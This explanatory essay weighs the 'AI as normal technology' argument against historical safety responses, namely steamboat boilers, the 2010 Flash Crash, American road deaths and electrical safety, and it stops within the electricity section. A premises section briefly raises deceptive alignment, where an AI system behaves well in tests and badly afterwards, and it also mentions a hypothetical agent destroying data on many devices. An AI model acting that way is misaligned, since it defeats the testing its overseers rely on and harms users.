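# How Societies Adjusted to the Harms of Cars, Electricity, Aviation and the Internet, and What That Shows About AI

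## What is the claim that societies adjust to a technology's harms?

Societies adjust to a new technology when lawmakers, companies, engineers and users change what they do in response to the harm it causes. Road deaths led to seat belts and driving tests, and fires from electric wiring led to wiring codes. Aviation and the internet have broadly similar histories, though the responses have varied greatly in speed and success. Since 2025, this history has mattered to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect AI's harms to develop gradually enough for people to notice and correct them, and they cite earlier technologies as evidence.

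The best-known version of that position is the normal-technology view, which the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that human and institutional change will set the pace of AI's effects, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can stay in control throughout. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

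In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology as one that firms in many sectors use, that has room to keep improving, and whose improvements make research in those sectors more productive. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, call electricity and information technology probably the two most important so far, and date the electrification of the United States from 1894 to 1930. Aviation fits the definition only loosely, because most businesses don't build flight into what they make.

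### Why the effects should come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to workplaces, laws and habits. Narayanan gives programming as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of World Bank slides with the same title as the essay. The language model is the invention, an editor that writes code is the innovation, and the people who make simple apps with it are early adopters.

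The stages move at different speeds, and rapid progress in the first does not necessarily speed up the last. The essay's main example is electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity gains from electricity took decades to arrive in full and barely showed up in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

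Where mistakes can cause serious harm, caution slows progress further. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the ones already there had performed well.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025), puts two claims at the core of its thesis. The benefits and risks of AI both come when people deploy it, and a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes. People can step in at many points along that chain. If harm grows with use, and use grows over decades, there should be time to react.

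### The premises

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as the statement of a worldview, and they do not lay out the argument about harm step by step. Anyone who wants to test it against history has to do that first. It seems to need five premises:

1. Harms appear while they are still small.
2. People can see them and trace them to a cause.
3. Institutions respond.
4. The response arrives before the damage is beyond repair.
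5. AI will follow the same course.

The authors state the last of these openly, as an assumption. They take AI to be similar enough to past technologies that established patterns should hold "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". But the pattern they name is diffusion theory, which concerns how quickly people adopt a technology. They leave the reader to make the further inference that societies will correct AI's harms the way they corrected past ones.

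They also state that institutions respond to harms, and explain how. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a product is, and workers can rarely judge how safe a workplace is, so a company that skimps on safety can push the cost of accidents onto other people. Its competitors then have to skimp too. Companies stop competing this way once regulators make them bear that cost through inspections, liability or labelling.

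Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason specific to AI for expecting harms to appear early. A system will have to perform reliably in less critical work before an organisation trusts it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The argument holds for faults that early trials reveal, but it is weaker for a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem to address during development and after release.

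The claim depends on two premises that they don't assert. The first is that people can generally see a technology's harms and trace them to a cause. They concede that this has been extremely hard with social media. The second is that the response will come in time. They acknowledge that adoption could move so fast that regulators act too late, and answered in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. That addresses the speed of adoption, but some damage would be irreparable even if regulators acted promptly.

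### The historical cases

As evidence that regulation can end a race to the bottom, Narayanan and Kapoor cite fire safety in the American garment industry, food and worker safety in meatpacking, steamboats, mining, and early aviation, all from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Elsewhere they add the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. They give no death tolls for the older cases and do not say how long the remedies took. Most of these cases also concern single industries, whereas the evidence for the other half of their argument, that technologies diffuse slowly, comes from technologies that spread everywhere, such as computers and the electric motors that factories adopted.

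Steamboats are a useful case because the harm was so obvious. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces the response. In 1824 the boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A member of Congress promptly introduced a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but it did not pass. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst.

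The Institute's team spent five years on experiments, and at one point blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. But the separate printing of the report had only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. People were still confused about the causes of explosions in the late 1840s.

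Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Langlois and colleagues call the inspections it set up "rather toothless". Under a stronger law passed in 1852, a passenger steamboat could not get its papers until its owners complied. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper in Harvard's repository, lists the earlier obstacles: opposition from owners, disagreement about why boilers exploded, and serious doubt whether the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property. Everyone could see the explosions, but tracing them to a cause took far longer, which suggests that the second premise should be split into one about seeing a harm and one about finding its cause.

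Regulators responded to the Flash Crash much faster. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell 998.5 points and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash*. Staff at the two American market regulators published preliminary findings twelve days later and a full joint report on October 1, according to the securities regulator, the SEC (2010). The regulators had already begun a trial of new circuit breakers in June, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. These rules pause trading in a security when its price moves too far, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* explains.

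Regulators acted without waiting for agreement on the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor write only that automated high-frequency trading "is thought to have played a part", and an analyst quoted by WatersTechnology denied that high-frequency traders were responsible. Still, this case was unusually favourable, with advantages that steamboat passengers lacked: the fall was visible on every trading screen, agencies with the data and the legal authority already existed, and most of the damage to prices reversed within the day.

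Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and what they call unique dynamics. They accept that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons, but argue that nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI, because people near the plants felt the danger and pushed back. The exclusion is reasonable for an essay of that scope, but it limits the conclusions the history can support, since a record of civil aviation safety, for example, doesn't cover bombing.

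### What the authors ask for

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, want governments to invest in resilience rather than assume that problems will sort themselves out. Resilience is a society's capacity to limit harm, absorb it and recover from it, and much of the work of building it has to happen before anything goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more money for research on AI risks. They also want companies to disclose more about high-stakes systems.

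They repeat the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, noting that the social effects of cars and social media were unpredictable and that institutions will have to react nimbly to unforeseen effects of AI. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and admit that their thesis might be wrong. More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that existing institutions need serious reform and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

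Narayanan still expresses confidence about catastrophic risk, summing up the state of preparation in his slides as "We have work to do but we're on track." The historical question is how often earlier societies did similar work in time.

### Harms that would break the argument

Three kinds of harm would cause trouble for it, each at a different place.

Latent harm builds up for years before most people can see it or trace it to its cause. Someone who plays loud music through headphones every day may notice nothing at twenty but struggle to follow a conversation at fifty. Such harm does not fit the premise that people can see a problem and trace it. It may well start small, but that doesn't help anyone if nobody is looking for it.

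Harm is irreversible if stopping or correcting its cause does not undo it within a human lifetime. If someone fells a two-hundred-year-old oak by mistake, planting a sapling the same afternoon will not replace it within the lifetime of anyone now living. Such harm breaks the premise that societies respond before the damage is beyond repair. Every death also fits this definition, but the premise concerns whether a society can recover, so the hardest tests are cases where damage persists or keeps spreading after people have dealt with the cause.

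In single-event harm, a large share of the damage comes from one event, leaving little chance to learn from smaller ones. A family that keeps all its savings in cash at home can lose everything in one house fire, after years in which the arrangement seemed to work. The premise that harms appear while they are still small fails in such cases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the possibility that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could misbehave and destroy data everywhere at once. They propose preventing any one company from gaining that much control.

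A harm can belong to more than one of these groups. Hearing loss from loud music, for example, is latent and usually permanent.

### Measuring adjustment

Several measures can show whether a society has adjusted, and they can give different results. One is harm per unit of use, such as deaths per million miles travelled. Another is total harm, such as deaths per year. A third is the adjustment lag, the time from the first clear evidence of a harm to a step that substantially reduces it.

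Steamboats show how far the first two can diverge. Langlois and colleagues assembled figures for boiler explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries. The totals in the last column are their death rate multiplied by the miles that passengers and crew travelled.

| Year | Person-miles travelled (millions) | Deaths per million person-miles | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 409 | 0.245 | 100 |
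| 1850 | 1,624 | 0.158 | 256 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.040 | 111 |

Between 1835 and 1850 the death rate per mile of steamboat travel fell by about a third, but travel quadrupled, so deaths rose to more than two and a half times their earlier number. Even in 1860, with the rate down by more than four-fifths, explosions killed slightly more people than in 1835.

One bad explosion can dominate a single year's deaths, so averages are more reliable. The same data imply about 149 deaths a year in the eight years through 1852 and about 72 a year in the next eight, although people travelled some 70 percent more. The new law doesn't explain the whole drop, because in the years just before it many boats had fitted "doctor pumps", which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues find that the 1852 law, unlike the 1838 law,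 had a dramatic initial effect, but that boilers were becoming safer per mile long before either. They suggest that federal research may have done more good than federal rules.

The length of the lag depends on which events mark its start and end. From the *Aetna* in 1824 to the law of 1852 is 28 years, and from the *Helen McGregor* it is 22. Ending the count at the 1838 law would make the lag look too short, since that law changed little. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues cite, estimated that explosions killed some 3,270 people across the United States between 1816 and 1848, so the lag did considerable harm. The first new rule after the Flash Crash came within about two months, but that counts as the adjustment lag only if circuit breakers substantially reduced the danger, and in 2010 observers of the industry did not know whether they would.

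Rates also depend on whom statisticians count. American railroads in 1900 had 0.057 deaths per million passenger miles, which appears much lower than the rate for steamboats in 1850. But that figure leaves out railroad employees, ten of whom died for every passenger who did.

None of these measures works well for the harms that most threaten the argument. Clear evidence of a latent harm comes late, and if response time is counted from that point, a government can appear to have reacted quickly to damage that had been building for decades. The rate of a single-event harm can be zero until the day it happens.

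## What brought down the death rate on the roads?

People could see that cars were dangerous without any scientific research, because crashes kill in public, one or two people at a time. (Exhaust also did harm, through lead and carbon dioxide, but far less visibly.) FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the US Federal Highway Administration, starts with 36 deaths in 1900 and has a figure for every year since. If societies adjust to the harms of any technology, they should have adjusted to car crashes. By the usual measure, deaths per mile driven, the United States did adjust, and the rate is now about one twenty-second of what it was in 1921.

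| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 24.08 | 13,253 |
| 1961 | 737 | 4.92 | 36,285 |
| 1966 | 926 | 5.50 | 50,894 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 4.41 | 55,600 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 3,324 | 1.10 | 36,640 |

The last row comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle safety standards. The oldest figures are rough. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first mileage estimates to 1923 and gives that year's death rate as 18.65, compared with FHWA's 21.02.

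To see how much the rate matters, apply the 1966 figure to the miles Americans drove in 2025:

3.32 trillion miles ÷ 100 million × 5.50 ≈ 183,000 deaths

That is five times the actual number. The safety laws that began in 1966 don't account for the whole difference, because the rate had already fallen by more than three-quarters in the previous 45 years. As with the steamboats, for a long time use grew faster than the death rate fell. Mileage grew sixtyfold between 1921 and 2025, and nearly three times as many people died on the roads in 2025 as in 1921. Total deaths didn't peak until 1972, and they are still only a third below that peak.

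### Blaming the pedestrian, then the driver

In the early 1920s most of the people killed in traffic in American cities were pedestrians, and many were children. The historian Peter Norton writes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that people of the time saw the street as belonging to everyone and the motorist as an intruder. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati petitioned for a vote on requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against the measure, and voters rejected it.

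Norton argues that the scare in Cincinnati pushed the industry to organise. Motoring groups popularised the word "jaywalker", based on a slang term for a bumpkin, to describe people who crossed the street where they liked. A trade association offered newspapers ready-made accident reports that tended to blame the pedestrian. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that directed pedestrians to use crosswalks, and other cities copied it. Society had adjusted to the car, but not in the way the petitioners had wanted. Safety now meant teaching children to keep out of the road and punishing reckless drivers, and few people in authority considered how the car itself harmed the people inside it.

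Even so, the death rate fell steeply, to about 11 per 100 million miles by 1939. Better road surfaces, traffic lights, stronger brakes, driving licences and growing experience with cars probably all helped, but national totals don't show how much each contributed.

### Making the crash survivable

The idea that engineers could make a crash survivable came largely from outside the car industry. Hugh DeHaven, who had lived through a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in the First World War, spent years studying people who had survived falls from great heights, and noticed that they had usually landed on something that gave way. At Cornell, he and others then collected police and medical reports on car crashes to find out which parts of the car injured people. Rigid steering columns and hard dashboards were among the worst, along with doors that burst open and let people fall out.

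William Haddon, a physician at the New York State health department, gave this work a theory. Doctors trace malaria to a parasite, and Haddon traced injury to energy that reaches the body faster than tissue can withstand. A driver's mistake may start a crash, but the driver's survival depends heavily on how abruptly the body stops. If it slows at a constant rate, the deceleration is

a = v² / 2d

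where v is the speed and d is the distance over which the body comes to rest. Someone travelling at 30 miles an hour who stops within 5 centimetres, against a steel column, undergoes about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. Spread the stop over half a metre, with a belt that stretches and a front end that crumples, and the figure drops to about 18. Haddon also divided each accident into the time before, during and after the impact, and looked for measures to take at every stage. Blame became a secondary question.

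Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, took the case to the public in November 1965 with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He accused manufacturers of knowing how to build safer cars but spending the money on styling. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. By then, road deaths had climbed by 40 percent in five years as a large generation of teenagers began to drive, and the death rate had also begun to rise. Both chambers of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it, and President Johnson signed it that September. Haddon became the first head of the new federal safety agency.

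The first federal standards took effect in January 1968. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the new requirements of the period included seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a padded instrument panel, a windshield that resists penetration and a dual braking system. The act also made manufacturers notify owners of safety defects and, from 1974, repair them free of charge, as they still do in recalls today.

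### Getting people to wear the belt

For more than a decade, the new equipment did much less good than it could have, because older cars without it stayed on the road and most people with seat belts didn't fasten them. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), by the retired NHTSA analyst Charles Kahane, estimates that vehicle technology prevented about 4,000 deaths in 1978. That number barely changed over the next six years because belt use declined.

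Regulators had already tried to make people wear seat belts. Cars of the 1974 model year came with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed the requirement before the end of 1974. State laws requiring people to wear belts were more successful. New York's took effect in December 1984, and most other states followed within a few years. Kahane's estimate of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, the steepest rise in the series, although the belts had hardly changed.

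Airbags took longer still. Federal officials first proposed requiring automatic protection in 1969. The Reagan administration scrapped a later version of the rule in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not given adequate reasons. A 1991 law then required airbags in every new car from the 1998 model year. They turned out to matter less than seat belts. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) credits belts with saving 13,941 lives in 2015 and frontal airbags with saving 2,573.

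Campaigners against drink-driving tried to change drivers' behaviour. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, and in 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Crashes involving a driver over today's usual legal limit killed about 21,000 people in 1982. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* reports that such deaths fell by 478, or 3.9 percent, in 2024, which implies a total just under 12,000, even though Americans drove twice as many miles as in 1982.

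Lower speeds also helped reduce deaths. In 1974, with fuel scarce after the Arab oil embargo and a new national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, deaths fell by 9,000, or 16 percent, while mileage fell by only 2.5 percent.

The adjustment lag was long for such a visible harm. By the mid-1950s, the Cornell group had good evidence of how car interiors injured people. Kahane estimated that vehicle technology prevented a tenth of potential deaths among people in cars and light trucks by 1978, and a quarter by 1989. Measured to 1989, the lag was more than thirty years, over half of it after Congress had acted.

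### Peltzman's objection

The death rate fell faster before federal regulation began in 1966 than it did afterwards. It fell by an average of 3.2 percent a year from 1921 to 1966, and by 2.7 percent a year from 1966 to 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 2025 would have been about 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.10. This doesn't show that regulation made the roads more dangerous, because the earlier trend was unlikely to continue without it. A country can pave its main roads and put up its first traffic lights only once, and the rate had stopped falling several years before Congress acted.

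The economist Sam Peltzman made a more careful version of the case in 1975. He fitted an equation to data from the years before federal regulation, relating road deaths to income, the cost of accidents, driving speeds, alcohol consumption and the share of young people. He then used it to project how many people would have died in the years up to 1972 without the new rules, and compared that with the actual count. His most confident result, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

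Peltzman's explanation was that drivers take more risks when crashes are less harmful to them. Belts and padding protect drivers, who give up some of that added safety by driving faster or less attentively. Occupants survive more of their crashes, but there are more crashes, and some of the extra ones kill pedestrians. Economists still call this the Peltzman effect. In the abstract of his 1975 monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he acknowledged that regulation had probably lowered the real cost of an accident by more than the market would have.

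The dispute, then, is over whether riskier driving cancels all of the benefit or only some of it. That is hard to settle with national totals, especially in the early years. Kahane's figures imply that in 1972 vehicle technology prevented only about 5 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among people in cars and light trucks. The error in a projection could easily hide an effect that small.

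Leon Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other studies that had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. His later *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed records on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, rather than totals, to compare vehicles covered by federal standards with those that were not, allowing for type and age. The regulated cars had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Because Robertson measured deaths per mile rather than per crash, deaths in any extra crashes caused by overconfident drivers would have raised the rate for regulated cars.

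Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, noted that many researchers at the time shared Peltzman's view that the standards had failed to save lives. When Graham and Garber reworked the main study behind that view, they found that its conclusion depended on the form of the equation.

Pedestrian deaths give another rough check on whether belts and airbags led people to drive more dangerously. These deaths fell by almost half between the early 1980s and 2009, as Americans took to belts and airbags. People may have walked less in those years, so the fall doesn't rule out some riskier driving, but it makes it unlikely that riskier driving cancelled out the benefit.

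### Counting the lives saved

The most complete estimate on the other side of the debate is Kahane's, that vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He based it on NHTSA's evaluations of individual devices, which typically compare cars made just before and just after a model received a device.

Kahane explains the method with an example. Suppose that 1,000 drivers die in head-on collisions with other vehicles, in cars of 1960 design and without belts. Evaluations found that energy-absorbing steering columns cut such deaths by 12.1 percent, that three-point belts cut the remainder by 42 percent, and that airbags cut what was then left by 25.3 percent:

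- 1,000 × (1 − 0.121) = 879
- 879 × (1 − 0.42) = 510
- 510 × (1 − 0.253) = 381

Together, the three devices save 619 of the 1,000 drivers. The actual model works backwards from real deaths, say 381 belted drivers in cars from 1999. It removes the effect of the airbag, the belt and the steering column in turn until it reaches the 1,000 drivers who would have died without them. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith" in one respect, since nobody can identify the people a belt saved.

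Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half the total. Energy-absorbing steering columns come next with about 80,000, followed by frontal airbags and better door locks with roughly 42,000 each.

Kahane's estimate does not measure what federal regulation achieved, because it includes devices that manufacturers fitted before any rule required them and others that no rule ever required. Better door locks, for instance, came in during the 1960s under the industry's own standards. The belt figures depend as much on state laws as on federal ones. The estimate also leaves out recalls, safer roads, better ambulance care and the campaigns against drink-driving.

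The method also assumes that safety devices don't change how people drive, which Peltzman disputed. Many of the percentages measure a person's chance of dying once a serious crash has happened, so they would miss any increase in the number of crashes. Kahane also admits that the world without these devices is hypothetical. His model estimates that occupant deaths would have passed 61,000 a year in the mid-2000s without them, but the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing long before then.

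Even researchers who agree that the standards worked can disagree widely about how many deaths they prevented. Robertson estimated about 37,000 for 1975 to 1978. Kahane's yearly figures for the same period add up to about 14,000, even though he also counts the effect of voluntary devices.

The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA*, a magazine report on the agency's study. Kahane finds that vehicle technology, including greater belt use, cut the risk by 56 percent. That alone would have left 44 percent of the original risk, but only 19 percent remained, so everything else must have cut the remainder by a further 57 percent. Technology and all other changes therefore contributed about equally. Federal rules account for a good part of technology's contribution, and Peltzman's estimate of zero looks much too low,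 but the rules on car design cannot explain most of the fall on their own.

### The American exception

Other rich countries had the same belts and airbags, and in recent years most have done much better than the United States. Naumann, West and colleagues compared the United States with 27 of them in *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*. Between 2013 and 2022, the American death rate per head rose by 22.5 percent, while the median change in the other countries was a 19.4 percent fall. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* covers 35 countries, some of them poorer. Their combined road deaths rose by 1.5 percent from 2014 to 2024, but fell by 11.8 percent if the United States is excluded. Nearly half of the road deaths in those 35 countries in 2024 were in the United States.

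The comparison depends a good deal on the measure, as Zipper (2026) notes in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric*. In the table below, the rates per head are from Naumann and colleagues. The rates per mile for the other countries are the International Transport Forum's death counts divided by its traffic volumes.

| Country | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2022 | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, 2024 |
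|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.14 | 0.31 |
| Sweden | 2.17 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 3.35 | 0.61 |
| France | 4.98 | 0.85 |
| South Korea | 5.30 | 1.18 |
| United States | 12.76 | 1.19 |
| Czechia | 5.01 | 1.26 |

Per mile driven, the road death rate in the United States is about the same as South Korea's and slightly lower than Czechia's. Per head, it is more than twice as high as in either country, largely because Americans drive so much more, often in cities where they have little choice. The per-mile rate takes that driving as given. Even per mile, the American rate of about 1.1 is almost three times Sweden's, so it is far above the lowest rate that is technically possible.

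Progress also reversed when American road deaths rose by a third, from 32,479 in 2011 to 43,230 in 2021. In 2020, the pandemic cut driving by 11 percent, yet deaths rose by 7 percent, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). Deaths have fallen every year since 2021. The latest federal estimate is 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026). That is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles driven, the second-lowest rate on record for any half-year.

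Pedestrian deaths rose by 80 percent from 2009 to 2023, compared with 13 percent for everyone else on the roads, according to PeopleForBikes' *New Study Highlights Recent Decline in Pedestrian Deaths*. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that pedestrian deaths fell from 7,593 in 2022 to 7,080 in 2024. TRIP gives 6,529 for 2025.

Bigger vehicles are one likely cause of the increase in pedestrian deaths. Naumann and colleagues report that SUVs, vans and pickups made up 79 percent of new sales and leases in 2022, and that a pedestrian hit by an SUV or pickup is 50 to 100 percent more likely to die than one hit by an ordinary car. They also point to wide, fast roads lined with shops, where pedestrians have to cross several lanes of traffic. Three-quarters of the deaths in 2024 happened in the dark, and a similar share happened away from intersections. No one has yet shown convincingly how much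 each of these causes contributed to the increase.

The Peltzman effect, in which drivers take more risks because they rely on electronic aids and airbags, seems unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in American pedestrian deaths. Drivers in other rich countries have much the same equipment, yet the median pedestrian death rate in those countries fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2022, while the American rate rose by half.

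American vehicle rules did little to protect pedestrians. Of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's estimate, fewer than 3,000 were those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Engineers had learned to manage the energy of a crash to protect people inside the car, but a pedestrian's safety still depended mostly on the driver's speed and attention.

### The toll worldwide

The World Health Organization estimates that 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025. The 21 percent in the title of its announcement, *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), is the fall in the death rate after 2011, a period in which the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. The number of deaths fell by only 9 percent, according to *WHO new data*, from the road-safety charity iRAP. The Global Burden of Disease study gives a higher estimate of 1.34 million deaths in 2023, which Adhiambo (2026) reports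 in *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*.

Poorer countries have about 60 percent of the world's vehicles and 92 percent of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Deaths fell by 36 percent in WHO's European region and rose by 17 percent in its African region. Seat belts, crash tests and drink-driving laws are decades old, so ignorance of what works cannot be the main obstacle. Governments still have to pay for safer roads and enforce the rules, and much of the new traffic is motorcycles. The number of motorcycles in the world more than tripled between 2011 and 2025, and their riders are now nearly a third of those killed.

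## How did electricity become safe in homes and reliable in cities?

Like car crashes, the first deaths from electric power happened in public. In the 1880s New York lit its main streets with arc lamps that ran on thousands of volts, and the lighting companies strung their wires on crowded poles beside the telegraph lines. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above the corner of Chambers and Centre Streets. His burning body hung there for more than an hour while thousands watched, according to an online history from the City University of New York. Telegraph wires did not normally carry enough current to kill, but one of them had touched a lighting wire elsewhere.

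New York State had ordered companies to bury their wires in 1884, and the companies had resisted for five years. After Feeks's death, they won an injunction that stopped the mayor from cutting the wires down. A court lifted the injunction that December, and city crews removed miles of wire. A report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes the city as nearly dark at night and says the Brush lighting company dismissed about 500 men. The Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, had put the death toll from lighting wires at two or three men a week. That figure may be unreliable, because the article also drew on Thomas Edison, who was selling a rival low-voltage system.

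### Fire insurers write the first rules

Electrical fires cost insurers money from the start. One insurer counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills by 1881, according to *NEC History*. The next year the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, adopted wiring rules that its New York counterpart had written, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*. Other groups wrote their own, and by 1895 the country had five conflicting codes. Engineers, insurers and representatives of the telegraph and street railway companies met in New York in March 1896 to agree on one. They took the best rules from all five, along with some from Germany and England, according to Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine. The result was the National Board's *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which is still in use after many revisions.

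Good wiring was little help if the equipment connected to it was faulty. William Merrill, a young engineer, inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, which ran without a major electrical fire (UL Research Institutes, *Our History*). He then opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894 (Brady, *129 Years*). Insurers and manufacturers paid for the early tests. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, whose mark still appears on American appliances.

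The federal government got involved later. In 1913, its Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began work on a safety code mainly for power lines and the people who maintained them. According to the bureau's account, republished by NIST, this code ran parallel with the private one, and the bureau wanted no conflict between them. Congress did not create an agency for the safety of consumer products until 1972.

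Insurers could enforce private wiring rules by charging more for a badly wired building or refusing to cover it. Cities and states later wrote the National Electrical Code into law. Unlike the companies in Narayanan and Kapoor's race to the bottom, fire insurers already paid for the damage, so they acted without waiting for a regulator. But they had much less reason to worry about shocks, since a fire policy doesn't pay when someone is electrocuted, and no reason to worry about coal smoke or the toxic PCBs in transformers. The Bureau of Standards still described the code as one for fire protection.

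### Protecting people from shock

A fuse or circuit breaker mainly protects the wiring. It cuts the power when more current flows than the wires can carry without overheating, which in most American household circuits means 15 or 20 amperes. A person can die from far less. Wet skin can bring the body's resistance down to about 1,200 ohms, so at 120 volts the current is

120 V ÷ 1,200 Ω = 0.1 A

A tenth of an ampere through the chest can stop the heart from pumping, but a 15-ampere breaker would not react to it.

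Grounding protects people from a common fault. If a live wire comes loose inside a washing machine and touches the metal case, anyone who touches the case can get a fatal shock. A ground wire provides a low-resistance path from the case back to the electrical panel, so a large current flows at once and trips the breaker. The code required grounded outlets in new homes from 1962.

A ground-fault interrupter protects someone who drops a radio in the bath or cuts through the cord of a hedge trimmer. It compares the current flowing out along one wire with the current returning along the other. In a healthy circuit the two are equal, and their magnetic effects cancel in a small ring that both wires pass through. If 8 amperes go out and only 7.99 come back, the missing hundredth of an ampere is flowing somewhere else, possibly through someone's body to the ground. The imbalance induces a voltage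 in a coil around the ring, which triggers a switch that cuts the power.

Charles Dalziel, a professor at Berkeley who had studied how much current people could withstand, developed the device in 1961. Household versions trip at about 5 milliamperes. UL's standard also limits how long they may take:

T = (20 / I)^1.43

where I is the leaking current in milliamperes and T is the time in seconds. At 6 milliamperes, which is painful but seldom dangerous, the device may take more than five seconds. At 100 it has a tenth of a second. The code required interrupters for outdoor outlets from the early 1970s, for bathrooms from 1975 and for kitchens from 1987.

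Accidental deaths from electric current in the United States stayed at roughly 1,100 a year through the 1970s. They fell to 670 in 1990 and about 400 in 2000, although Americans used over 60 percent more electricity in 2000 than in 1980. Interrupters contributed to the decline, but so did double-insulated tools, stricter workplace rules and a drop in the number of people putting up rooftop antennas that could touch power lines. The benefit of cutting the power automatically is clearer in the case of hair dryers. In the early 1980s more than a dozen Americans a year died when a hair dryer fell into water. From 1991 UL's standard required a plug that cuts the power when this happens, and such deaths almost disappeared.

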